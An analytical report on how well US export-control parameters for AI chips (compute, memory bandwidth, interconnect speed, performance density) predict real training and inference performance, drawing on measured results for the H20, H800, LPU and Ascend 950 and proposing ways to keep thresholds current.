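Assuming that everything fits on one chip overstates the H100's performance. The weights leave 10 GB free on an H100 and 26 GB on an H20. If the model needs about 0.33 MB per token to store conversations, as Llama 3 70B does, the H100 has room for 30,000 tokens in total and the H20 for 79,000. An H100 serving 295 users could keep only about 100 tokens for each. Providers spread large models over several chips partly for this reason.

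*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues that, outside the largest data centres, a decode chip needs memory capacity more than compute or bandwidth. It proposes a chip with a lot of ordinary memory and low bandwidth, and would use many cheap cards to make up for the low bandwidth. The US rules have no threshold for memory capacity.

How operators divide the work among chips can matter more than which chips they use. Liu calculates that 16 H20s running a recent DeepSeek model can hold about 70 conversations of 8,000 tokens if every chip keeps a copy of each conversation, and about 644 if each chip keeps only its own users' conversations.

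The crossover at 44 users is also specific to this kind of model. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Different users' tokens go to different experts, and Liu estimates that 64 tokens together need about 87 per cent of the experts in a layer. The chips must therefore read almost all the weights at each step, even though each token uses only a small share of them. By the same calculation as before, a group of H20s running V3 would be limited by memory bandwidth up to about 670 users, and would outperform an equal number of H100s up to about 800. Memory bandwidth is therefore a better predictor for mixture-of-experts models than for the 70-billion-weight example, although a provider with hundreds of chips may well serve more than 800 users at once.

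### The case for combining parameters

Since each parameter predicts part of a chip's performance, a rule could use several together. Ning and Wentzlaff of Princeton University examined this approach in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025). They identified which design features are constrained by the US limits on TPP, link speed and performance density. They then searched through simulated designs that complied with those limits and estimated how fast each would run language models.

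The optimised designs were up to 4 per cent faster in prefill and 27 per cent faster in decode than a restricted chip. A chip that complies with the rules could therefore outperform one the rules were meant to keep out of China. The larger gain in decode is expected from the H100 and H20, because a limit on TPP holds back prefill but leaves a designer free to speed up decode.

*A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023), an earlier paper from the same Princeton group, simulates one layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as it processes eight prompts of 2,048 tokens in 16-bit numbers. Compared with the GA100, the die inside the A100, one design with less compute took 3.25 times as long in prefill but only 0.1 per cent longer in decode, and it used 57.8 per cent as much silicon.

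Four other designs had equal total compute and on-chip memory, divided among either a few large cores or many small ones. The design with the largest cores took 12.4 per cent longer than the GA100 in prefill and 30.8 per cent longer in decode, probably because decode has too little work per step to use a large core fully. TPP would not distinguish that design from the other three.

*SPAD* (2025) bases a design method on such findings. It starts from the H100 and removes what a prefill chip or a decode chip doesn't need, aiming to match the H100's performance at lower cost.

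Ning and Wentzlaff also measured how well different metrics narrow down a chip's performance. Designs with the same peak compute can run a model at very different speeds. When they added constraints on the architecture, the range of speeds narrowed by a factor of up to 42.4.

Nvidia's L20 and H20 both have a TPP below 2,400, but the L20, with 864 GB/s of memory bandwidth, would need 81 milliseconds to read the 70 GB model, while the H20 would need 17.5. Knowing only that a chip's TPP is below 2,400 therefore leaves a range of possible read times at least 63.5 milliseconds wide. Also knowing that its memory bandwidth is between 3,500 and 4,000 GB/s reduces the range to between 17.5 and 20 milliseconds, which is 25 times narrower.

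The 42.4 figure is the best result among the combinations the Princeton researchers tried, and it describes the spread among simulated designs. A combined rule wouldn't necessarily predict the speed of real chips 42 times as accurately, because real chips also differ in their software.

From this they argue for "architecture-first" rules. Officials would decide which work to limit, find the chip features that determine speed at that work, and set limits on those features. Current rules test whether a company designed or marketed a chip for data centres. The same approach could replace that test with a description of a gaming architecture that is inherently poor at AI, and exempt any chip that fits it. Nvidia's RTX 5090D lost AI compute but almost no graphics performance, which suggests this is feasible.

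In *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*, a talk on the same research, Ning (2025) added that the existing rules make chips more expensive to manufacture and that architecture-first rules could reduce this cost. The density limit, for example, can raise the cost because designers can meet it by adding silicon.

More parameters would mean more work for exporters and laboratories. BIS took until 2026 to define link speed properly, and a limit on the size of a core or an on-chip memory would need an equally careful definition. Chip companies can also run the simulations officials use to find which features matter, and learn which unrestricted features to improve. A combined rule therefore has to include every feature that matters for the task.

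### What happened on real chips

The most useful measurements of the H20 come from researchers in China and Hong Kong, who compare it with the H800. For most purposes the H800 can stand in for the H100, despite its slower NVLink.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, used reinforcement learning to train models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights on mathematical problems. For their cost comparison, they took rental prices from another paper: $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20. Per dollar, the H20 was 2.72 times as good at writing attempts, and the H800 was 3.12 times as good at updating the weights. Taking out the rents gives the speed of one H20 as a fraction of one H800:

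- Writing attempts: 2.72 × 1.85 ÷ 5.28 ≈ 0.95
- Updating weights: (1 ÷ 3.12) × 1.85 ÷ 5.28 ≈ 0.11

(Their printed costs, up to three cents for a single generated token, are far too high, but a mistake in the unit would not affect these ratios.)

The H20 was therefore slightly slower than the H800 at writing attempts, although it should have been 19 per cent faster judging by memory bandwidth. The result also falls short of the Institute for Progress's figure, which gave the H20 a 20 per cent advantage over the H100 in inference. In training, one H800 did the work of about nine H20s. Yan and colleagues were surprised that five H20s could not match one H800, because they took five H20s to have the same theoretical compute as one H800. According to the specifications, it takes 6.7 H20s to equal the theoretical compute of one H800. They attribute part of the shortfall to the difficulty of spreading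 training over so many chips.

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2025) compares six H20s with two H800s, which together cost about the same. Each set trained an 8-billion-weight model on two kinds of task. In FrozenLake, a game, the model takes 20 to 100 turns and keeps rereading a growing record of what has happened, so prefill dominates. The H800s took as little as 53% as long as the H20s. In GEM-Math, the model takes fewer than five turns and reasons at length in each, so decode dominates, and the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s.

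The six H20s outperformed the H800s in the second test because they outnumbered them three to one. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, each H20 worked at only 42 to 68 per cent of an H800's speed, even on a task that should have suited it.

The H200 has the same compute as the H100 and 43 per cent more memory bandwidth. But with both chips running at 700 watts, *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) measured only 10 per cent more tokens per second on the H200 (2,418 against 2,191). At the lowest power limit tested, the H100 was faster, at 781 tokens per second against the H200's 572. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that the H100 was up to twice as fast as Intel's Gaudi 2 in prefill, which is close to the ratio of their compute.

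The table compares these results with predictions based on the specifications. Each figure is the speed of the first chip, or group of chips, divided by that of the second.

| Chips | Work | Predicted from compute | Predicted from memory bandwidth | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 and H800 | Updating weights | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| H20 and H800 | Writing attempts | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Six H20s and two H800s | Mostly prefill | 0.45 | 3.6 | 0.53 at the lowest |
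| Six H20s and two H800s | Mostly decode | 0.45 | 3.6 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| H100 and Gaudi 2 | Prefill | 2.3 | 1.4 | up to 2 |
| H200 and H100 | Inference | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| MI300X and H100 | Inference | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.84 |

Compute predicts training and prefill performance fairly well. For work that is mostly decode, memory bandwidth is a better predictor than compute, but predictions based on it are consistently too high.

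One reason is that few real tasks consist only of decode, and another is that chips often fail to use the bandwidth they have. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) ran Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights on four H100s for 32 users at once, and the chips used only 32 per cent of their peak memory bandwidth in decode. When several chips share a model, each reads its part of a layer in millionths of a second, so the delays in starting each calculation and exchanging results take up much of the time. The H100s drew 90 per cent of their rated power in prefill and 34 per cent in decode. Adiletta and colleagues were arguing for a new decode chip of their own, but they note that Nvidia's published benchmarks agree with their measurement.

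In a simple copying test on an H20, Liu reached 81 per cent of the chip's rated bandwidth. At that speed, reading the 70 GB model takes 21.6 milliseconds, instead of 17.5 at the full rate. Liu also reached 89 per cent of the chip's peak 8-bit compute when multiplying matrices.

AMD's MI300X, in the last row of the table, poses the biggest problem for rules based on specifications. It has more compute and memory bandwidth than the H100 but was slower in both inference and training. In training, its best result was 16,843 tokens per second, compared with 24,853 for the H100 at a reduced power limit. The likely reason is that developers have spent many more years tuning their software for Nvidia's chips. Parameters therefore work better for comparing chips from one manufacturer than chips from different manufacturers. A threshold based on Nvidia's chips will tend to overstate how capable other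 companies' chips are, at least until their software improves.

Link speed was the worst predictor in the comparison of the H20 and the H800. The H20's NVLink is more than twice as fast, but the H800 trained about nine times as fast. Links matter more for inference on very large models. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) examines Nvidia's claim that its Blackwell chips are 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. Part of the difference comes from Blackwell's larger high-bandwidth networks, which help with some workloads, and part from comparing 4-bit models on Blackwell with 8-bit models on the H200. The claim also leaves out Blackwell's higher price. After adjusting for these factors, IFP estimated that the two generations give about the same inference performance per dollar on many workloads, and that Blackwell gives up to five times as much on the workloads that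 suit it best.

### Longer answers and reinforcement learning

The long answers of reasoning models shift work from prefill to decode, and DeepSeek's own service gives an idea of how far. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, each of its H800s processes 4,026 new input tokens per second in prefill or writes 1,850 tokens per second in decode. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, those rates imply the following shares of chip time:

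| Length of answer, tokens | Prefill, chip-seconds | Decode, chip-seconds | Decode's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 30,000 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 94% |

Long answers also lengthen the stored conversations, which the chip has to read separately for each user. The next table adds this reading time and shows the H20's decode speed as a multiple of the H100's for the 70-billion-weight model.

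| Users served together | Very short conversations | 8,000 tokens each | 30,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 295 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 1.03 |

With 30,000 tokens per user, the H20 still decodes faster than the H100 regardless of the number of users. Its larger memory also helps, since at 100 users the model and conversations would fill 14 H100s or 11 H20s. Memory bandwidth therefore predicts decode speed for long reasoning even on busy servers, where TPP would otherwise be the better predictor. The effect would be smaller for models that compress their conversations heavily, as DeepSeek's do.

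In reinforcement learning, developers can choose how many attempts to run on a chip at once. According to *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026), a large batch produces more tokens in total, but each attempt gets a smaller share of the memory bandwidth and takes longer to finish. The paper recommends running the few longest attempts on high-bandwidth chips and large batches of short ones on cheaper chips.

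Decode is only part of the process, however. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a test that used 40 H800s to write attempts and 32 to update the weights. Gao and colleagues timed a model learning to fix software on 32 H800s. The average step took 366 seconds, of which writing took 54 per cent, updating the weights 23 per cent, and starting up the test environments 15 per cent. If more memory bandwidth made writing 19 per cent faster, the whole step would be only about 9 per cent shorter.

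The speeds measured by Yan and colleagues make it possible to estimate how an H20 would do at the whole job. If g is the share of an H800's time that goes on writing attempts, and the rest goes on updating weights, then:

H20 speed ÷ H800 speed = 1 ÷ (g ÷ 0.95 + (1 − g) ÷ 0.11)

| Share of H800 time spent writing | H20 speed ÷ H800 speed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 |
| 56%, as in *OrchestrRL* | 0.22 |
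| 70%, as in *RollArt* without the environments | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.95 |

Even if writing took 90 per cent of the time, an H20 would do only about half as much as an H800, because it is much slower at the remaining 10 per cent. A limit on TPP therefore still slows down a developer who has only H20s. The estimate probably overstates the H20's performance on software tasks, which involve 30 to 50 turns and a lot of prefill. Long answers make compute less important, but it regains some importance as developers train more models to act as agents over many turns.

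Developers who own both kinds of chip can avoid most of this penalty. Yan and colleagues compared three clusters of about equal cost: one with 32 H800s, one with 88 H20s, and one with 24 of each. The mixed cluster used the H20s to generate text and the H800s to update weights, and it finished training 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the other two. Chinese companies had legally bought H800s before the October 2023 rule, so an H20 was worth more to them than its own specifications would suggest.

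## Does the parameter keep its meaning as chips change?

A threshold can stay in force for years, while chip companies bring out a new generation every year or two. The number can go out of date, because a speed that only the best chips reach one year is ordinary a few years later. BIS can correct this by changing the number. But designers also find new ways to build fast chips, so the definition can stop measuring what officials had in mind, and BIS then needs a new formula.

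### How quickly the numbers go out of date

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT calculated growth rates from 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between the mid-2000s and 2025. They found that 16-bit compute doubled every 1.43 years, or grew by 62 per cent a year. Memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, or grew by about 23 per cent a year.

Suppose BIS sets a threshold for each at the level of the best chip on sale that day. If the trends continue, later chips exceed the thresholds by these factors:

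| Years later | Best chip's compute ÷ threshold | Best chip's memory bandwidth ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 11 | 2.8 |

Nvidia's link speed falls between the two. It rose from 300 GB/s on the V100 in 2017 to 1,800 GB/s on the B200 in 2024, doubling about every 2.7 years.

Compute and memory thresholds set for the same chips also become mismatched over time, because chips' ratio of compute to memory bandwidth doubles about every 2.5 years. The January 2026 limits both fit the H200 and MI325X. Ordinary new chips will tend to exceed the compute limit well before the memory limit. The memory limit will then matter mainly for chips whose designers have cut compute but not memory.

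The exact rates are open to dispute. Earlier studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that 16-bit compute grew by only 36 per cent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch's wider selection of 170 devices and its separate treatment of ordinary and matrix units. Even at the lower rate, the best chips would go from matching a compute threshold to nearly double it in two years.

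Whether this matters depends on BIS's aim. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 will do as much arithmetic in 2030 as it did in 2023, so a fixed threshold still makes sense if BIS wants to withhold chips above a fixed speed. Better algorithms will get more out of that speed, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If BIS instead wants to keep China a set distance behind, a fixed threshold lets the distance grow every year until BIS raises it.

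Washington did move it, in December 2025, by agreeing to H200 sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate the effect by dividing the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, by that of its best exportable chip. Their ratios imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300:

- With the H20 as the best exportable chip: 56,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 23.6
- With the H200: 56,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 3.54

The second figure equals the gap under the 2022 rule, because the H800, then exportable, had the same AI compute as the H200. So one policy decision undid the whole effect of the 2023 tiers on this measure. If the H200 remained the best exportable chip and compute kept doubling every 1.43 years, the gap would return to 23.6 in just under four years. Measured by TPP per dollar, the gap was always smaller, and it fell from 5.16 to 2.57.

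### The formula that BIS replaced in 2006

US officials had already seen a definition fail, in their controls on whole computers. For more than a decade they used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In outline, the exporter rated each processor and then added the ratings, with a discount for every processor after the first:

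processor's rating = operations per second × (1/3 + bit length ÷ 96)

The rating counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 16-bit operation as half. In the 1990s, makers of cheap processors added multimedia instructions that split a 64-bit space into four 16-bit numbers and handled all four at once. Those four operations counted as two full ones, so a processor's rating could double even though it was no better at simulating physics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) found that counting short operations overstated the scientific capability of such systems by up to a factor of two.

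CTP also failed to separate the machines that officials worried about from those they didn't. Vector supercomputers, expensive machines that apply one instruction to long rows of numbers, were more useful for national security work than clusters of ordinary processors with the same rating. China could already build such clusters, and several were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only 64-bit arithmetic and gives vector processors three times the weight:

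APP = sum of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second, in trillions)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The new threshold of 0.75 therefore allowed an ordinary cluster 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine 0.83 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 a rough approximation of how the two kinds of processor compared on real applications.

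APP suited weapons simulations but would be useless for AI chips. The A100, released in 2020, performs 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The B300 performs about 1.3 trillion because Nvidia used the silicon for AI arithmetic instead, so APP would rank it far below the A100. TPP counts operations on short numbers again, and it avoids CTP's mistake by weighting each operation in direct proportion to its bit length.

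People had suggested adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the computer formula since 1999. BIS rejected these ideas because they "raised definitional problems" or required more confidential data from manufacturers. BIS had the same difficulty with link speed on AI chips.

### Four-bit arithmetic

Halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's speed, which leaves its TPP unchanged. Nvidia's B300 is an exception. Epoch AI gives its peak speed as 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed.

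| Bit length | B200, trillion operations per second | B200, TPP | B300, trillion operations per second | B300, TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2,250 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 13,500 | 54,000 |

BIS uses a chip's highest score across bit lengths, so the B300's TPP is 50 per cent above the B200's, even though the B300 offers no extra computing speed to a developer who trains in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The B300's TPP is 3.54 times the H200's, but at 16 bits the ratio is about 2.3.

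For a provider that can run its model in 4-bit numbers, TPP instead understates the B300's advantage over the H200. The H200 has no 4-bit mode, so it has to use 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second. The B300 is 6.8 times as fast, which is twice the ratio of their TPP scores.

The same distortion affects the November 2026 limit on data centres, which is 12,000,000 TPP. About 222 B300s or 758 H200s would reach the limit, but at 16 bits the 222 B300s do only as much work as about 505 H200s. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold.

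Storing weights in fewer bits also weakens a limit on memory bandwidth. A chip with 1,400 GB/s of bandwidth takes 100 milliseconds to read a model of 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, 50 milliseconds at 8 bits and 25 at 4 bits. The same threshold therefore allows four times as many tokens per second with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights.

Shorter number formats should eventually stop adding speed, since there is little room below 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues make this point in response to Nvidia's claim that AI compute rose a thousandfold between 2016 and 2024. The claim compares 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit on the newer one, and the newer figure includes a doubling for matrices with many zeros. Without the factor of four for shorter numbers and the factor of two for zeros, compute rose about 130-fold.

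### Several dies in one package

BIS does not count traffic inside a package as interconnect bandwidth. When a designer puts more dies into each package, the measurement no longer includes some of the traffic that a link limit was meant to slow.

In the earlier all-reduce example, eight H100s shared every layer of a model. The next table also uses eight dies, limits each package to 400 GB/s, and varies how many dies share a package. It leaves out the much faster exchanges inside the packages.

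| Packages | Dies in each | Exchange time ÷ arithmetic time, forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 |

A limit of 400 GB/s per package therefore becomes less of an obstacle as packages grow, even though the dies have less external bandwidth in total. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to raise the maximum package size from 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

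Performance density is a more stable measure as long as the dies are identical, but it changes when they differ. Nvidia's Rubin generation moves the circuits for external links onto separate dies. Suppose a company moved 160 square millimetres of such circuits from an 800-square-millimetre die to a separate one made with older, flat transistors. Those circuits would no longer count towards the area, so the density would rise by 25 per cent with no change in speed.

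Stacking logic dies on top of each other, which Epoch AI expects in Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028 and in Huawei's Ascend chips in 2030, will raise the question of how to count die area. The current definition includes the whole area of every eligible logic die, so the areas of two stacked dies should be added together, leaving the density unchanged. If BIS treated a bonded stack as one die and measured it from above, the density would double.

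### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

The memory thresholds assume that a chip fetches a model's weights from DRAM. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, a processor for decode, keeps them in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die. Wheatley reported in August that Nvidia had begun full production of the Groq 3 LPX, the system built from these chips (*Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, 2026).

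According to NVIDIA, each chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150,000 GB/s. Eight chips perform 9,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1,200 trillion each, so each has a TPP of about 9,600. Five hundred megabytes is tiny for a language model, so operators spread the model over many chips. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needs 140 of them. If they work in turn, each on its own layers, reading the whole model takes 70 ÷ 150,000 seconds, or about 0.47 milliseconds. The H20 needs 17.5. (The chips also lose time passing results along.)

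The January 2026 memory limit counts only DRAM. Each tray of eight LPUs can include some DRAM, but the limit excludes the chips' main working memory, whose bandwidth is 23 times the limit. The limit was meant to restrict fast decode, but it would miss one of the fastest decode chips on the market.

The LPU does exceed other thresholds. Its TPP is twice the 4,800 at which any data-centre chip needs a licence, and its links carry 2,500 GB/s, more than double the 1,100 GB/s threshold reported for the April 2025 letters. Interconnect bandwidth is a useful measure here because a chip with so little memory has to exchange data with many neighbours. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security also limited case-by-case review to chips already on sale in the United States, which excludes the LPU because Nvidia didn't announce it until March.

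On those figures, it is hard to see how Nvidia could export the chip to China freely. Yet The Information reported that Nvidia planned to ship small quantities there by the end of 2026 and already had several orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*. Two Nvidia employees reportedly said that the chip needed no changes because it already complied with US export rules. Nvidia called the report incorrect and said it had no LPU sales in China and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap". An unmodified LPU wouldn't be a China-specific product, so the denial doesn't rule out later sales of the ordinary version.

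The reported plan also shows a problem with scoring chips one at a time. In Nvidia's design, GPUs handle prefill and reread the stored conversations during decode, while LPUs hold most of the weights. Nvidia can't sell its newest GPUs in China, so it reportedly rewrote the software to let LPUs work with processors available there. An older GPU paired with LPUs would be much better at decode than its own memory bandwidth suggests.

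BIS could extend the memory limit to SRAM, but counting SRAM bandwidth would raise every GPU's score, because all GPUs have on-chip caches that are much faster than their DRAM. A limit on SRAM capacity might separate the LPU from GPUs more easily, since the H100 has only about 80 MB of cache. But some AMD server processors have more than 1,000 MB, so a capacity threshold would also need a second condition.

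### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions, which Epoch AI says share a compute die. The 950PR is for prefill, and the 950DT is for work that needs faster memory, such as decode. The table lists estimates of their speeds when running the 70-billion-weight model, again with 8-bit weights.

| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 1,600 | 4,000 |
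| Processing a 4,000-token prompt | 0.56 s | 0.56 s |
| Writing one token for one user | 44 ms | 17.5 ms |

Total processing performance (TPP) is the same for Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT, although the 950DT generates text 2.5 times as fast for a single user. Memory bandwidth distinguishes the two chips but doesn't reflect that they are equally good at prefill, the stage when a model processes the prompt. Huawei therefore loses little by using the 950PR for prefill and saving its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to the cheap memory in phones and laptops.

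Before such designs, HBM was a fairly good sign that a chip was meant for serious AI work. BIS relied on this sign in 2023, when it told foundries to look for HBM combined with more than 50 billion transistors. The 950PR probably has no HBM and the LPU has none, so a foundry following that advice would have missed both.

If an American company split its products in the same way for export, the wording of the rule would matter as much as the numbers. A rule that applies only to chips above both a compute limit and a memory limit would exempt a prefill chip with slow memory and a decode chip with little compute, which the buyer could then combine. A rule that applies to chips above either limit would cover both chips.

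### Dense chips from older factories

CSET treats performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. The link is loose, because a simpler design can also do more arithmetic per square millimetre. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, simulates a specialised AI chip called Galileo on a 12-nanometre process, well behind the A100's 7-nanometre process.

| Chip | Process | TPP | Area, mm² | Density |
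|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 7 nm | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| Galileo G7 (simulated) | 12 nm | 5,184 | 498 | 10.4 |
| Ascend 950 | 7 nm class | 8,000 | about 800 | about 10 |
| H100 | 5 nm class | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |

Galileo saves space by leaving out 64-bit arithmetic and much of the control and storage circuitry of a GPU. In the simulation, it was 2.5 times as fast as the A100 in inference and 2.2 times as fast in training. A larger version was 40 per cent faster than the H100 in inference and 10 per cent faster in training, but was slower at training BERT, the language model in the test.

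Nobody has built Galileo, and almost all of its density advantage over the A100 comes from its assumed clock speed of 2.4 GHz, compared with the A100's 1.4 GHz. At equal clock speeds, the two chips would have about the same density, which would still be impressive given Galileo's much older process.

The article also estimates how much a better process helps. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres could speed up the arithmetic 14.5 times, but it doesn't speed up the memory. If arithmetic takes 64 per cent of the time and the rest stays the same:

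speedup = 1 ÷ (0.36 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5) ≈ 2.5

The most favourable case for language models is 2.9. Density can therefore rise much faster than useful speed.

The rule would cover a specialised chip like Galileo, since its TPP is above 4,800 and its performance density is above 5.92. The density threshold would still pick out chips that get a lot of compute from little silicon, but it would no longer show that a chip came from an advanced factory. For a chip made on a process with flat transistors, performance density can't be calculated, because the chip has no applicable area and the formula divides by zero.

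### CPUs that score like AI chips

A central processing unit (CPU) runs a computer's ordinary programs. BIS didn't list CPUs as intended targets of 3A090, but the entry covers any chip that meets the thresholds. Designers have been adding matrix units to CPUs so that customers can run AI models without a separate accelerator. CSET examined more than 900 AI products and found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence for China, while 13 Intel Xeons appeared to fall in the lower tier.

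A Xeon processor's export-control status can depend on which clock speed the exporter uses. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, and each can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. Its two dies have a total area of about 1,526 square millimetres.

| Clock speed | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GHz, base | 249 | 1,992 | 1.3 | Exempt |
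| 2.9 GHz, all cores boosted | 380 | 3,041 | 2.0 | Lower tier |

The notes to 3A090 specify the highest speed theoretically possible, which suggests using the boosted figure, and CSET does so where Intel publishes one. CSET still wants BIS to clarify which figure to use, because CPU makers seldom advertise operations per second.

This CPU has a higher TPP than the H20. But it reads its memory at only about 360 GB/s, so it would generate about five tokens per second with the 70-billion-weight model, compared with 57 for the H20. CPUs are more useful for smaller models. Alibaba Cloud advertises Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver has replaced some of its Nvidia GPUs with them.

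CSET finds arguments for and against exempting CPUs. An exemption would give China more capacity for inference and free some of its AI chips for training. Controlling CPUs would reduce American companies' sales (27 per cent of Intel's 2023 revenue came from China) and encourage buyers to switch to Chinese CPUs. A control would also be easy to satisfy, since Intel could disable the matrix units. Intel did something similar to its 2021 desktop processors, first in firmware and later with fuses.

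### Keeping the thresholds up to date

The simplest way to keep thresholds current is to revise them on a schedule. Compute thresholds need more frequent revision because chips' compute grows faster than their memory. A threshold on total processing performance (TPP) becomes as outdated in two years as a memory threshold does in about 4.7 years, so a single review schedule would not suit both.

In 2006, BIS based one computer threshold on manufacturers' forecasts of the chips they would be making at the end of 2007. The transistor limits for foundries rise on set dates, but the increase from 35 to 40 billion between 2027 and 2029 is tiny compared with the usual growth in compute.

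The old computer controls also show that officials can easily forget to update numbers. BIS raised its main threshold several times but repeatedly overlooked a figure of 500 MTOPS in another part of the regulations. Another threshold, for sales to countries under anti-terrorism controls, was still at about the level of Intel's 386, a processor from 1985, when BIS converted it to the new formula in 2006. Changes to the main threshold also had a formal requirement: a 1997 law made the president report to Congress 60 days before any change.

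A second approach ties the threshold to the best available chip, which could be American or Chinese. A threshold set at half the TPP of Nvidia's B300 would be 27,000 today and would rise as Nvidia's chips improved. In August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP argued against following American progress and proposed a "rolling technical threshold" instead. Its press release, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, describes this as allowing a marginal improvement over the best chips China can make at scale. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, later introduced a similar idea in a bill, the SCALE Act, which sets the limit at 110 per cent of those chips' performance.

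If the Ascend 950 is the reference, a limit of 110 per cent comes to a TPP of 8,800, which would allow the H20 and exclude the H200. The memory bandwidth limit would be 1,760 GB/s based on the 950PR and 4,400 GB/s based on the 950DT, and only the second would allow the H20. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026 but only about 320,000 of the 950DT, some of them with smuggled memory. Officials would have to decide whether the 950DT output counts as Chinese production at scale.

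The limits would also change as Huawei's chips improve. Huawei plans to offer four times the compute and 14,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth by late 2028. If it delivered that in volume, the limits would rise to a TPP of about 35,000 and a memory bandwidth of nearly 16,000 GB/s. Exporters can't work out these limits from a data sheet, so BIS would have to estimate Chinese production and publish new limits regularly. This approach gives officials a principle for setting the limits, but it doesn't help when the parameter itself has stopped working.

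Export controls are harder to design around if they limit several parameters and require a licence for any chip that exceeds even one limit. A memory limit covers the H20, which falls below the threshold for total processing performance (TPP). TPP and link limits cover the LPU, which the memory limit misses. To avoid the controls, a designer would have to find an architecture that is fast but stays within all three limits.

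The drawback is that more ordinary products exceed at least one limit, and each limit becomes outdated at its own rate. Exemptions can reduce the first problem, but they also need updating as new designs appear. For instance, BIS could exclude most CPUs by exempting chips with low DRAM bandwidth, but this would also exempt the LPU unless BIS added a condition on links or on-chip memory.
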